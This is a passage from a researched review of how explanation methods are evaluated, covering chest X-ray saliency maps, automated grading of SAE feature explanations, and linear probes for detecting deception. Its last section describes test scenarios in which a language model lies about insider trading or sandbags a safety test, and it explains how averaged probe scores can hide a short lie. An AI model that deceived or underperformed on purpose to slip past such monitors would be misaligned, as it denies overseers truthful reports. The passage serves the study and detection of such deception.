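Saporta and colleagues turned each heat map into a region by keeping the pixels above a cut-off, which an algorithm set to separate bright pixels from dim ones. Overlap is a strict measure, since two regions of equal size that share half their area score only one third. The second measure, the hit rate, is the share of cases in which the map's hottest pixel, or the radiologist's chosen point, falls inside the reference outline, regardless of the shape of the region being scored.

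GradCAM on the DenseNet-121 network generally did best, but all seven methods did worse than the radiologists. On average, GradCAM's overlap was 24% lower than theirs and its hit rate was 29% lower. Its overlap was significantly lower on five conditions and significantly higher on two, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung tissue) and consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material). Its hit rate was significantly lower on seven conditions and not significantly higher on any.

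An earlier version of the analysis, limited to GradCAM, gives absolute hit rates for several conditions. These rates differ somewhat from the later figures but show how much the hit rate depends on the condition. Two entries, marked "about", are calculated from the percentage gaps that the researchers reported.

| Condition | GradCAM hit rate | Radiologists' hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.90 | 0.97 |
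| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (widened central chest) | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Consolidation | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| Pneumothorax (air around a collapsed lung) | about 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Lung lesion | 0.22 | about 0.86 |

Lung lesions also had the largest gaps in the later version, where GradCAM's overlap was 76% lower than the radiologists' and its hit rate 66% lower. The maps did worst on small, elongated or irregular findings and often merged several separate spots into one large patch, as expected with such a coarse grid. Small lesions are also the findings a busy reader would most want help locating.

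The heat maps were sometimes inaccurate even when the model's diagnoses were accurate. The model recognised support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest pixel landed on the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues say it is difficult to know whether the model or the mapping method causes such errors.

The comparison included only images on which the condition was present, so that maps weren't penalised for wrong diagnoses. This is a sensible way to measure localisation, but it leaves out false alarms, when a doctor would most need the map to look wrong.

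### Why the ceiling is below 100%

The reference outlines are matters of judgement, because a patch of pneumonia has no sharp edge on an X-ray and radiologists have to decide where it stops. In the earlier version of the analysis, the radiologists' highest average overlap with the reference was 0.71, for cardiomegaly. A heat map that scored 0.71 on cardiomegaly would agree with the reference as well as the radiologists did. To score 1, it would also have to reproduce the habits of the two people who drew the reference.

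Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, repeated the comparison with newly trained networks on 520 findings from the same benchmark. The radiologists' points fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. The rate for GradCAM was 57.5% on DenseNet-121 and 38.1% on a vision transformer, a newer design that processes an image as a series of patches.

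These scores should also be compared with chance. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (Qiu, 2026) reports that the reference outlines cover a median of 19% of the image, so a random point would land inside a typical outline about one time in five. On a scale where 19% is zero and the radiologists' 88.8% is one, GradCAM scores about 0.55 on DenseNet-121 and 0.27 on the transformer. These figures are rough because outlines vary greatly in size, but they are easier to interpret than the raw score of 57.5% on DenseNet-121.

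Heat maps can exceed the level of agreement between radiologists, however. Qiu found that the benchmark radiologists drew smaller regions than the reference group despite identical instructions, with a median of 68% of the reference area. A region of that size could not have an overlap above 0.68, even if it lay entirely inside the reference outline. A broad, blurry map may therefore match a large outline better than a careful radiologist does, which could partly explain why GradCAM's overlap on consolidation was 128% higher than the radiologists'.

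### Stricter tests of location

A random point is also too easy a baseline, because many conditions usually appear in the same place. The heart, for example, is always in roughly the same part of the image. Qiu therefore turned each heat map into a box and compared it with three boxes of the same size, one shifted from the original position, one placed at random and one at the centre of the image. A map passed for a given condition only if its box did better than the best of those three.

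ChestX-ray14 is a public collection with 984 boxes that radiologists drew for eight conditions. For cardiomegaly in this collection, a moved box met a lenient overlap criterion every time, so GradCAM's high hit rate on that condition in the 2022 benchmark is weak evidence that it can locate disease. On the other seven conditions, GradCAM and the simpler method it derives from, the class activation map (CAM), beat the moved boxes on two to four, depending on the network and the overlap measure. On the CheXpert outlines, GradCAM averaged 0.598 by the lenient criterion, slightly below the 0.606 for the moved boxes.

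Qiu also applied the test to the radiologists, because we could learn nothing about the maps from a test that nobody can pass. The radiologists beat their own moved boxes on four to seven of the seven or eight conditions that a moved box could not already solve. The range is wide because the result changes when the two groups of radiologists swap roles. At the low end, the radiologists did only slightly better than the maps.

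A low-scoring map can also contain real information about where an abnormality is. GradCAM's boxes for nodules on ChestX-ray14 met the criterion only 13% of the time. But in each of three training runs, the map's box found seven to ten nodules that the moved box missed, and the moved box found none that the map's box missed. Such a map is still far too weak to guide a radiologist.

The map can also change when the diagnosis stays the same. *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) tested eight methods on two public sets of chest X-rays. It checked whether the maps located the abnormality, passed the random-weights test, and stayed similar across separately trained models of the same design (repeatability) and of different designs (reproducibility). In the 2020 preprint, *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness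 of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, all eight methods failed at least one criterion. Five failed the random-weights test on one dataset but only two failed it on the other, so here too the result depended on the images.

Most of the methods were also less repeatable and reproducible than networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities. A hospital could therefore install a retrained version of its software, with the same accuracy, and find that the heat maps highlight different areas. To locate abnormalities, Arun and colleagues recommend a detection or segmentation network, which learns location directly from outlines.

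### Using a map to catch a wrong diagnosis

All of these tests measure whether the map is in the right place. But a doctor deciding whether to accept a warning wants to know whether the diagnosis is right, and Chapagai and colleagues tested that directly. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital, then ran them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network made 303,768 decisions. Between 47% and 66% of the warnings were false, so a map had many errors to help catch.

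For each map they calculated enrichment, the share of the highlighting that falls on the chest region divided by the share of the image that the region covers. A map spread evenly over the image has an enrichment of 1. They then used the AUROC to measure how well enrichment separated correct warnings from false ones, and compared it with the model's confidence, measured by how far the model's score lay from the threshold.

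| DenseNet-121 warnings | Enrichment of the map | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

Confidence is not a good detector of errors here, but the map was no better than chance at two of the three sites. When Chapagai and colleagues added enrichment to an error detector based on confidence, they ruled out an AUROC improvement of more than 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the detector worse for DenseNet-121. After accounting for confidence, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi, so the relationship the detector had learned was reversed there.

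Of all DenseNet-121's warnings for the Hanoi hospitals, 57% were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence would have lowered that to 42%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it only to 50%. Saporta and colleagues had suggested that maps may be safer to use when the model is confident, because confident predictions came with better-placed maps. The newer result makes that advice less useful, because a doctor who already has the confidence score gains almost nothing from the map when judging whether a warning is correct.

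For networks like DenseNet-121 there is a mathematical reason not to treat the map as a second opinion. Let A_k(x, y) be the activation of channel k at grid cell (x, y), w_k the weight that the network gives that channel for a condition, and N the number of cells. The network averages each channel over the grid, multiplies by the weights and adds a constant b:

score = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/N) Σ_xy A_k(x, y)

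The class activation map is M(x, y) = Σ_k w_k A_k(x, y). Swapping the order of the sums gives

score = b + (1/N) Σ_xy M(x, y)

The score is the average of the map plus a constant. If the network wrongly gives pneumonia a high score, the map must therefore be bright somewhere, and it can add only location to the information in the score.

Enrichment is a crude substitute for a radiologist's judgement, because a map that highlights the wrong lung still counts as being on the chest. The experiment does not show whether an expert who looked closely could find more errors, but Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

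Their results also show that a threshold chosen at one hospital can fail at another. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 still usually ranked patients with oedema (fluid in the lungs) above those without it, with an AUROC of more than 0.82, but at the threshold chosen at the training hospital its detection rate fell from 42% to under 1%. A hospital that checked only the AUROC, or only the maps, could have missed this drop.

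### Plausible maps and faithful maps

Agreement with radiologists measures whether an explanation looks right to an expert (plausibility), which is separate from whether it is faithful. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, defines a faithful explanation as one that identifies all and only the image regions that substantially influence the model's output.

Suppose a model recognises a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors insert to treat it. A faithful heat map would highlight the drain and score badly against a radiologist's outline of the collapsed area. The low score would be misleading, because the map would have shown that the model is useless for patients who have not yet been treated. A map that highlighted the collapsed area would score well but hide this problem. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness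 Gains* (2026) gives a similar example from real data, a well-known set of brain scans in which a model can predict the type of tumour from parts of the image outside the tumour.

Qiu's experiments show that a map can agree with radiologists without reflecting how the model makes its decisions. One of the maps marks how unusual each patch of an X-ray looks compared with the same patch in 1,000 others. It doesn't use the diagnostic model, so it can't explain that model's decisions. Even so, 50% of its boxes met a lenient overlap criterion, averaged over the conditions, against 48% for the class activation map and 53% for GradCAM. Multiplying the unusualness map by the model's own class map raised the figure to 60%. To test faithfulness, Qiu covered parts of each image and compared the resulting changes in the model's score with the maps. The combined map, which matched the radiologists best,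 was the least faithful of the three tested this way.

Commercial software can have the same fault. In *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, Zhang, Chao and colleagues altered X-rays so that a commercial prototype's AUROC dropped by 8.6% while its heat map stayed the same. Experts who tried to identify the altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time, so they would have had little warning from either the X-ray or the heat map.

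A faithfulness score is an alternative to overlap, but researchers have not agreed on how to calculate one. The usual approach is to remove or restore the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how the model's output changes. In one such test on chest X-rays, *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* reports 0.594 for GradCAM and 0.683 for a random mask. Taken at face value, these scores mean that GradCAM was worse than chance at finding the pixels that mattered. The ranking contradicted both the researchers' visual impression and another of their metrics, and they advise caution with the measure. An X-ray with most of its pixels missing is unlike the training images, so the model's output may change for that reason alone. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* adds that results depend on how large the removed pieces are, what replaces them, and whether the researcher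 tracks the model's confidence in its own prediction or in the true diagnosis.

A hospital looking for hidden shortcuts in a diagnostic model needs heat maps that are faithful, meaning they reflect the model's reasoning, and a high overlap score doesn't establish this. Overlap with expert outlines is the right standard for a radiologist who only wants help finding a nodule, and faithfulness hardly matters for that use.

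### Legal requirements

The European Union's AI Act classifies AI in medical devices as high-risk if the device needs an outside body's approval. Article 13 requires such systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, and the instructions must state the level of accuracy. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output correctly, using any available interpretation tools, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. None of these articles sets a minimum figure or expressly requires a manufacturer to measure how accurate an explanation is. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these duties to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest.

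In 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Canadian and British regulators issued guiding principles on the transparency of machine-learning devices. The principles call for manufacturers to communicate a device's performance and, when available, its logic, but set no numerical standard for either. The FDA judges whether a device performs well enough for its intended use, so it can weigh a missed tumour differently from an unnecessary scan. However, a manufacturer that displays a heat map beside each diagnosis has no official figure for how often the map must be right.

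## Automatic scores for explanations of features

Researchers have one language model write explanations of features and a second one grade them. This procedure produces the explanation scores that came out about as high for random networks as for trained ones. Researchers use it because they have far more features than people could check. GPT-2 XL, an early language model, has 307,200 neurons, and a single SAE often has tens of thousands of features. There is also no reference answer for an explanation, which is usually a sentence such as "responds to words for round shapes", whereas radiologists can outline a tumour and compare a heat map with the outline.

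Most decisions based on these scores are between research methods, such as which SAE design to use or which model should write the explanations. An auditor may also rely on a single explanation, for example when a feature labelled "deception" activates during a safety test. This requires a more reliable score, because the auditor needs that particular label to be right, and a high average over thousands of features doesn't establish that.

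### How one model grades another's explanation

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced the procedure at OpenAI for single neurons, and other researchers later applied it to SAE features. It has four steps:

1. Run the network over a large body of text and record where the feature is active.
2. Show a language model (the explainer) some of the passages with the strongest activations, with the active words marked, and ask for a short explanation.
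3. Give a second model (the scorer) the explanation and a new set of passages, and ask it to predict where the feature is active.
4. Compare the predictions with the recorded activations.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) print the prompts for one feature in *C2R*, a paper on a new way of training SAEs. The explainer saw 15 passages with words such as "round" and "circular" marked, in phrases about bowls, lunar craters and mosquito bites. The scorer then read an explanation about words for round or circular shapes and had to list which of 15 new passages should activate the feature. A passage about a watch with a circular bezel was easy to judge, but one about the eleventh round of a racing series was harder, because the explanation mentions shapes and the feature might respond to the word "round" in any sense.

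Researchers use three versions of the third step. In simulation, which comes from Bills and colleagues, the scorer predicts how active the feature is on every token. The score is the correlation between real activations a and predicted activations p, pooled over all tokens in all passages:

r = Σ(a − mean of a)(p − mean of p) / √[Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(p − mean of p)²]

A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and a score of 0 means they have no linear relationship. The scale of the predictions does not affect the score, so a scorer that predicts every activation at half its true strength still gets 1.

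In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) added two versions that take less compute and need only yes-or-no answers. In detection, the scorer reads an unmarked passage and decides whether anything in it should activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words are marked, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. If the feature is active in the passage, the marked words are ones that activated it. If not, software marks other words as decoys. A common score for both is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of active passages the scorer accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects. Guessing gives 0.5 regardless of the mix of active and inactive passages.

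A high score doesn't show that the network uses the feature. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, examined explanations that GPT-4 had written for the OpenAI project. They checked whether each neuron was active on all texts that refer to the stated concept and on no others, then intervened on the neuron to test whether the concept affected the output through it. Even the explanations with the highest confidence had high error rates and little causal effect. According to OpenAI's own summary of the project, people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4, though scores rose when more capable models wrote the explanations.

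### Why 97% agreement can go with a correlation of 0.74

Before trusting a model as the scorer, researchers usually compare it with people. Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators, who each made 450 predictions across 30 features. The annotators' predictions matched those of the scorer, GPT-5-mini, 97.3% of the time on average. But the feature scores calculated from each annotator's predictions had an average correlation of only 0.74 with those calculated from the model's, and for one annotator the correlation was 0.63.

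Both results can hold because the match rate concerns single predictions, while the correlation depends on how much the scores differ between features, and they differed very little. Four of the five SAE designs in the paper had average scores between 0.91 and 0.93, or about 14 correct predictions out of 15. One passage can therefore move a feature from the middle of the ranking to the top.

A rough calculation shows that the figures fit together. A match rate of 97.3% leaves about 12 disagreements among 450 predictions. Suppose they fall on 12 different features and are as likely to raise the model's score as to lower it. The annotator's and the model's counts of correct predictions then differ by one for 12 features and by zero for the other 18, which gives the difference a variance of 12/30, or 0.4. If both sets of counts have the same standard deviation s, then

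variance of the difference = 2s²(1 − r)

With r = 0.74, s is about 0.9 passages, so the reported correlation is what one would expect if features typically differed by about one passage in 15. If they had differed three times as much, the same 12 disagreements would have given a correlation of about 0.97.

Jin and colleagues used the score to check that their training method did not make features harder to explain (0.924 with the method, 0.921 without it), and the match rate supports that use. It would not support ranking the better SAE designs by differences of a few thousandths. When the researchers repeated training with five random seeds, the margins on such averages ranged from 0.005 to 0.012.

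The annotators also wrote their own explanations before making predictions. The comparison is therefore between a person and a model performing the whole procedure, and it does not show whether a person who read the model's explanation would have thought it was right.

### Checks where people disagree with each other

Agreement was lower in *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026), which explains "experts", the parts of some language models that each process a fraction of the tokens. For 150 passages covering 25 experts, two people and a model judged whether marked words fitted an explanation.

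| | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Person and person | 80.7% | 0.487 ± 0.165 |
| Person and model | 85.7% | 0.602 ± 0.150 |

The kappas are modest because chance agreement was high. Working backwards from the kappa formula gives chance agreement of about 62% to 64%, which is how often two judges would agree by chance if each said yes to about a quarter of the passages. The margins of error are too wide to conclude that the model agrees with people more than people agree with each other, and Lasy and colleagues claim only that the model is a comparably consistent judge.

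That is reassuring about the model but less so about the task, since two people given the same explanation and passage disagreed almost one time in five. Any judge must disagree with one of them on those passages, so no judge could have averaged more than about 90% agreement with the pair. The model's 85.7% is close to that limit, so a better model could raise it only slightly, while clearer explanations or stricter instructions might raise it more.

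Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, report higher agreement between a model judge and human raters on another kind of grade. The judge rates from 1 to 5 how well an explanation connects the text that activates a feature with the feature's effect on the output, and a 4 or above is a pass. Two interpretability researchers rated 40 features without seeing the model's grades or each other's. One researcher's pass decisions matched the model's on 38 features, and the other's matched on 37. The researchers agreed with each other on 37, with a kappa of 0.826. With only 40 features, a match rate of 95% (38 of 40) is compatible with a true rate from about 83% to 99%.

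The choice of features probably raised agreement in the 40-feature check. Liu and colleagues deliberately included low, middle and high scores, and clear successes and failures are easier to agree on than borderline cases. When a second model regraded explanations from the full experiment of 250 features, its pass decisions matched the first model's only 80.4% of the time. The 40-feature check is also not evidence about detection or fuzzing, because the judges were answering a different question.

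### What raters miss when they see only the top examples

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, found a flaw in earlier studies that paid members of the public to rate explanations. These studies usually showed raters only the images that activated a neuron most strongly. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs and its explanation is "animals". Every image shows an animal, so the raters approve the explanation. They never see the cats and horses that leave the neuron inactive. Such a test measures only recall, the share of activating images that the explanation covers, so a vague explanation can score well.

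Oikarinen and colleagues instead estimated the correlation between a neuron's activation and the presence of the concept over a whole collection of images. This resembles simulation, with people in place of the scorer. But raters get about 13% of judgements wrong, even for clear concepts such as lizards. If a concept appears in 1 image in 1,000, raters with that error rate would wrongly mark about 130 images for each one that contains it, which is the same base-rate problem that affects misuse alarms.

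The researchers mostly showed raters images on which the neuron was active and the concept was likely to be present, then corrected the estimate for this selection. They also used Bayes' theorem to combine the ratings with an initial guess about each image. Together, these steps reduced the estimated cost of the study from $108,000 to $720. The study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations, from 100 neurons in each of two image networks and five explanation methods, with 90 images per pair and two raters per image.

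The best method averaged a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.24, depending on the network and the initial guess. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that the methods ranked similarly in the human results and under an automatic score based on SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. Some of that similarity comes from the study's design, because one version of the human results also took its initial guesses from SigLIP. With a neutral guess, the same method still came first on both networks, but on one of them the method ranked fourth by the automatic score came second, ahead of third place by less than the margin of error. The study is therefore good evidence for which method is best, but only weak evidence for the order of the others.

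### Scoring without reading the explanation

A scorer can agree with people even when the test used to evaluate it is too easy. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, checked how well simple rules could score if they ignored both the explanation and the text. Such a rule's score is a chance baseline.

The main data came from Neuronpedia, a public website that collects SAE features, their explanations and stored fuzzing runs. Chen took 500 random features from an SAE on GPT-2 small and 1,001 runs in which language models had scored their explanations. Each run had 20 active passages and 5 inactive ones. The software had cut each active passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the peak fell on the ninth token in 91.3% of them. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the ninth token is marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models, which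 had read the explanations, averaged 0.838.

Neuronpedia had kept the passages and the models' answers but not the positions of the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the site's code. In active passages, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's highest, and these tokens can be identified from the stored activations. In inactive passages, it marks a fixed number of tokens at random positions, using the same random seed each time. Chen had to infer which version of the code had produced the runs. If that inference was wrong, the reconstructed marks in the inactive passages could be in the wrong places.

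To allow for this, Chen also calculated the expected result with those marks in random positions, and the rule's score fell to 0.880. The size of the drop makes sense because inactive passages average 3.6 marks among 17 tokens, so random marks would fall on the centre about a fifth of the time. The rule still had the higher average, but it beat the models in only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which is compatible with chance. The more cautious conclusion is that the rule does about as well as the models.

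A second rule avoids the uncertainty over positions because it uses only the number of marks. Inactive passages had 3.6 marks on average and active ones had 1.9, because the software used a looser definition of an active token to set the number of decoys. This rule scored 0.969.

Other public tools had similar faults in different forms.

| Test data | What the rule uses | Rule | Model scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
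| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Mark on the centre token | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, GPT-2 small | Number of marks | 0.969 | 0.838 |
| Neuronpedia, Gemma 2 2B | Number of marks | 0.981 | 0.794 |
| Delphi, a scoring library | Mark in one fixed position | 0.978 | no stored runs |
| OpenAI's simulation data | Order of the passages | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The first four rows give balanced accuracy for fuzzing, and the last gives the correlation for simulation. The Gemma result comes from only 27 runs on 12 features. OpenAI's files list the five most strongly activating passages for each neuron first, so a rule that predicts activity throughout those five and nowhere else beats GPT-4's published simulations on average. GPT-4 had not seen that order, so it could not have used it. Chen also devised the rule after looking at the data, which somewhat inflates its score.

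### Did the models take the shortcut?

The existence of a shortcut doesn't prove that the language models used it. Chen looked for cases where the centre rule gives the wrong answer and found 16 for each of three scoring models. Each model rejected all five inactive passages that had a mark on the centre and accepted 9 or 10 of the 11 active passages that didn't. This suggests that the models were reading the text, although 16 cases are too few to be sure. Their accuracy was somewhat higher on features where counting marks worked well, so they may have made some use of the count.

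The fault matters more in practice if it could change which features or methods score highest. To test this, Chen built a cleaner set of 64-token passages cut at random positions, covering 49 features, nearly all with 5 active and 5 ordinary passages. Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, did the scoring. Its simulation scores for the same features on the old and new passages had a rank correlation of 0.732. The old scores correlated less closely with the centre shortcut, at 0.512. By the criterion Chen had set in advance, these results did not show that the shortcut reorders the features.

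The average score fell from 0.478 on the old passages to 0.331 on the new ones, and scores fell for 44 of the 49 features. The passages also differed in length and in their mix of active and inactive text, so the shortcut may not account for the whole drop. The ordering test covers only one scorer and one SAE, and it might have missed a partial change in the order. A researcher who compares two explainers on identical passages has some reason to trust the ranking, but the difference between a score of 0.84 from one tool and 0.75 from another could come entirely from how the tools choose and mark their passages.

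Even the cleaner data, with ten passages per feature, were not enough to show which explanation of a single feature an auditor should use. Chen scored 105 alternative explanations for the 49 features. Scores on the old and new passages ranked different explanations first for 29% of features, but scores on two halves of the same set of passages did so about as often.

The shortcut is a more serious problem for models trained on such data. Chen trained a small scorer on the old Neuronpedia passages, and it reached 0.526 on new features. The same design trained without explanations reached 0.438, 83% as much. On the cleaner passages, the scorer trained with explanations fell to 0.193, so it had evidently learned a good deal about how Neuronpedia cuts its passages.

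### A repaired test and a rule for reporting

On the cleaner passages, the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, scored only 0.015, so position did not work as a shortcut. Jev scored 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 when Chen shuffled them between features. An open 8-billion-parameter model from Meta scored 0.194 with the real explanations and 0.019 with the shuffled ones. Both scorers therefore depend on the content of the explanation, and most of Jev's score came from picking out the right tokens within a passage.

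This repairs only simulation. For fuzzing, Chen worked out what a fair test would need but did not build one. Let TV be the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probability of any set of mark patterns in active passages and its probability in inactive ones. The best balanced accuracy that a rule can reach from the marks alone is then

½ × (1 + TV)

If the patterns are equally common in both kinds of passage, TV is 0 and no such rule can beat guessing. Software could make them equally common by copying the marks for each inactive passage from a randomly chosen active one. Lasy and colleagues had already done part of this by drawing the number of decoy marks from the counts on active passages.

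Chen proposes that researchers fix in advance a list of rules that don't use the explanations, then publish the scorer's result alongside the best result any of those rules achieves on the same items. The scorer's result counts as evidence about the explanation only if it is higher than the best rule's result and falls to that level or below when the explanations are shuffled.

The two conditions can lead to different conclusions. On OpenAI's 400 neurons, Jev scored 0.197 with the real explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so it clearly used them. But the rule based on passage order scored 0.227, so Jev would fail Chen's standard even though the explanations contain real information. The shuffled comparison seems more informative for finding out whether an explanation has any content, while the comparison with the best rule matters more for treating the level of the score as a grade.

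A similar baseline can explain large gaps between published results. Lasy and colleagues report F1, which combines precision P and the detection rate D as 2PD / (P + D). A rule that always answers "active" detects everything, and its precision equals the share b of active passages, so its F1 is

2b / (1 + b)

A scorer that marks every passage as active gets an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are active and 0.26 when 15% are. Earlier work on explaining experts reported F1 above 0.8 for most experts on evenly balanced passages. Lasy and colleagues ran the same method on data with 15% active passages and stricter scorer instructions, and its F1 averaged 0.383 on one model and 0.305 on another. Their own method averaged 0.49 and 0.60 on those models. Without the baselines, the older figure would look much better than the new ones.

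### From 1.7% to 90%

A cut-off can turn scores like these into a single figure that is easy to repeat. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published on 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, have one main job. About 7% have two related jobs, and researchers do not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. Hindustan Times, in *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), compared this work with a figure from 2023, when Cammarata, then at OpenAI, could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

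The 1.7% and 90% figures measure different things, so the difference between them does not show a fiftyfold improvement. The 2023 project graded explanations by simulation, which penalises an explanation for every activation it fails to predict. GPT-4's explanations averaged 0.160 on the 400 neurons that Chen sampled from the project. An explanation needs a score of 0.7 to account for about half the variation in a neuron's activations, because 0.7² is 0.49. Because the average score was so low, any demanding cut-off will leave very few neurons, and a more lenient one would have produced a much larger percentage from the same data.

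The 2026 estimate counts a neuron as having one main job even if it also has small, related ones. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under the new definition, this can count as one job that has expanded. In a simulation test, the explanation "text containing 'iy'" would miss the full phrase, which would lower its score. The new estimate also counts poles instead of neurons. A pole is apparently the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation, so a neuron with a different clear meaning on each side would count as two successes.

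The network is different too, but Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL. With modern AI tools, Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 of its neurons. The sampling margin of error is only about 4 percentage points and the network has not changed since 2023, so the rise from 1.7% must come from better explanations, a looser criterion or both. Grading the new explanations with the old simulation test would help separate these causes. It would also help to know how often the same tools find "one main job" in passages mixed together from several unrelated neurons, since a person looking for a common theme can often find one.

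Some of Cammarata's explanations fit cases that had looked unrelated, which a vague label would be unlikely to do. One neuron in an image network had seemed to respond arbitrarily to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues that it detects pointed shapes, and it does respond to foxes' faces and pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A neuron in a language model responded to "pr", strings of encoded characters and some Bengali text, and the encoded strings turned out to contain "pr" words. But Cammarata both proposed the theory and chose the examples, so they can't establish how common such neurons are.

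Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look like mixtures (IBTimes UK, *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, 2026). Cammarata calls the audit of Qwen preliminary and has promised a technical paper. Zvi Mowshowitz considers the essay an important advance but points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison (thezvi blog, 2026).

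Nanda also argues that, even if the 90% were right under a strict definition, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when active together with a neuron for socks. An auditor with an accurate label for each neuron would still have to work out what the combination does, and none of these scores measures that.

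## Deception probes and the problem of uncertain labels

An auditor can train a single probe to detect when a model is being deceptive, without interpreting thousands of neurons. Training and testing the probe requires examples of deceptive and honest statements, but researchers often can't tell which of a model's false statements are deceptive. This limits how precisely they can measure the probe's errors.

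The best-known probe of this kind comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2025). *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how to train it. Researchers take simple facts, such as that the blue whale is the largest mammal, and feed each one to the model twice as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the activations at one layer and fit a logistic regression that predicts which instruction the model was given. They leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text stops before anyone could tell whether the claim is true, for example at "The blue whale is the", and the probe has to learn the effect of the instruction to deceive.

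Like other linear probes, this one scores a reply by averaging over its tokens. With h_t for the activations at token t, w and b for the learned weights and constant, and T for the number of tokens,

score = (1/T) Σ_t (w · h_t + b)

Averaging token scores can hide a short lie in a long reply. If 10 tokens score 4 and the other 190 score 0, the reply's average is only 0.2.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the probe on Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model from Meta. In one scenario, the model plays a trading bot that has acted on an inside tip, and its boss asks whether it had inside information. In others, it deliberately does badly on a safety test (sandbagging) or plays a role that encourages lying. The probe's AUROCs were above 0.96. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat replies would trigger the probe, and reported a detection rate of 96% on the role-play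 scenarios.

That detection rate depended on a mistake in the code. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found that the released program had pooled the tokens of all the chat replies and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded, instead of the score that 1% of replies exceeded, as the method was described. After the correction, detection on the role-play scenarios fell to 73.2%, so the original threshold must have been too low. For example, if 20 of 1,000 chat replies are 10 tokens long and score high throughout, while the other 980 are 200 tokens long and score low, the high-scoring tokens are only 0.1% of the total. They barely affect a threshold based on tokens, but they would set off false alarms on 2% of replies. A separate reproduction in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) gives 86.7% detection at 1% false alarms,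 with an AUROC of 0.963.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged their probe insufficient as a defence. They noticed that the threshold was unstable and that a small change, such as reading a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. The probe also sometimes fired on completely honest replies. Using it as a defence means committing to one threshold, so a high AUROC doesn't help if the detection rate at that threshold is unpredictable.

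### Ordinary chat or honest answers in the same scenario

A probe with a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary chat will rarely flag a reply to someone asking for a recipe. The rate could be much higher when a model answers honestly despite having a reason to lie, and those are the situations a safety auditor studies.

Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 replies from such scenarios, of which 100 are deceptive, and the probe catches 95 of them. If 1% of the honest replies trigger the probe, there are 9 false alarms, and 91% of all alarms are correct. If the probe partly responds to the scenario itself, and 30% of the honest replies trigger it, there are 270 false alarms, and 26% of all alarms are correct. A test on ordinary chat could show the same 1% false alarm rate in both cases.

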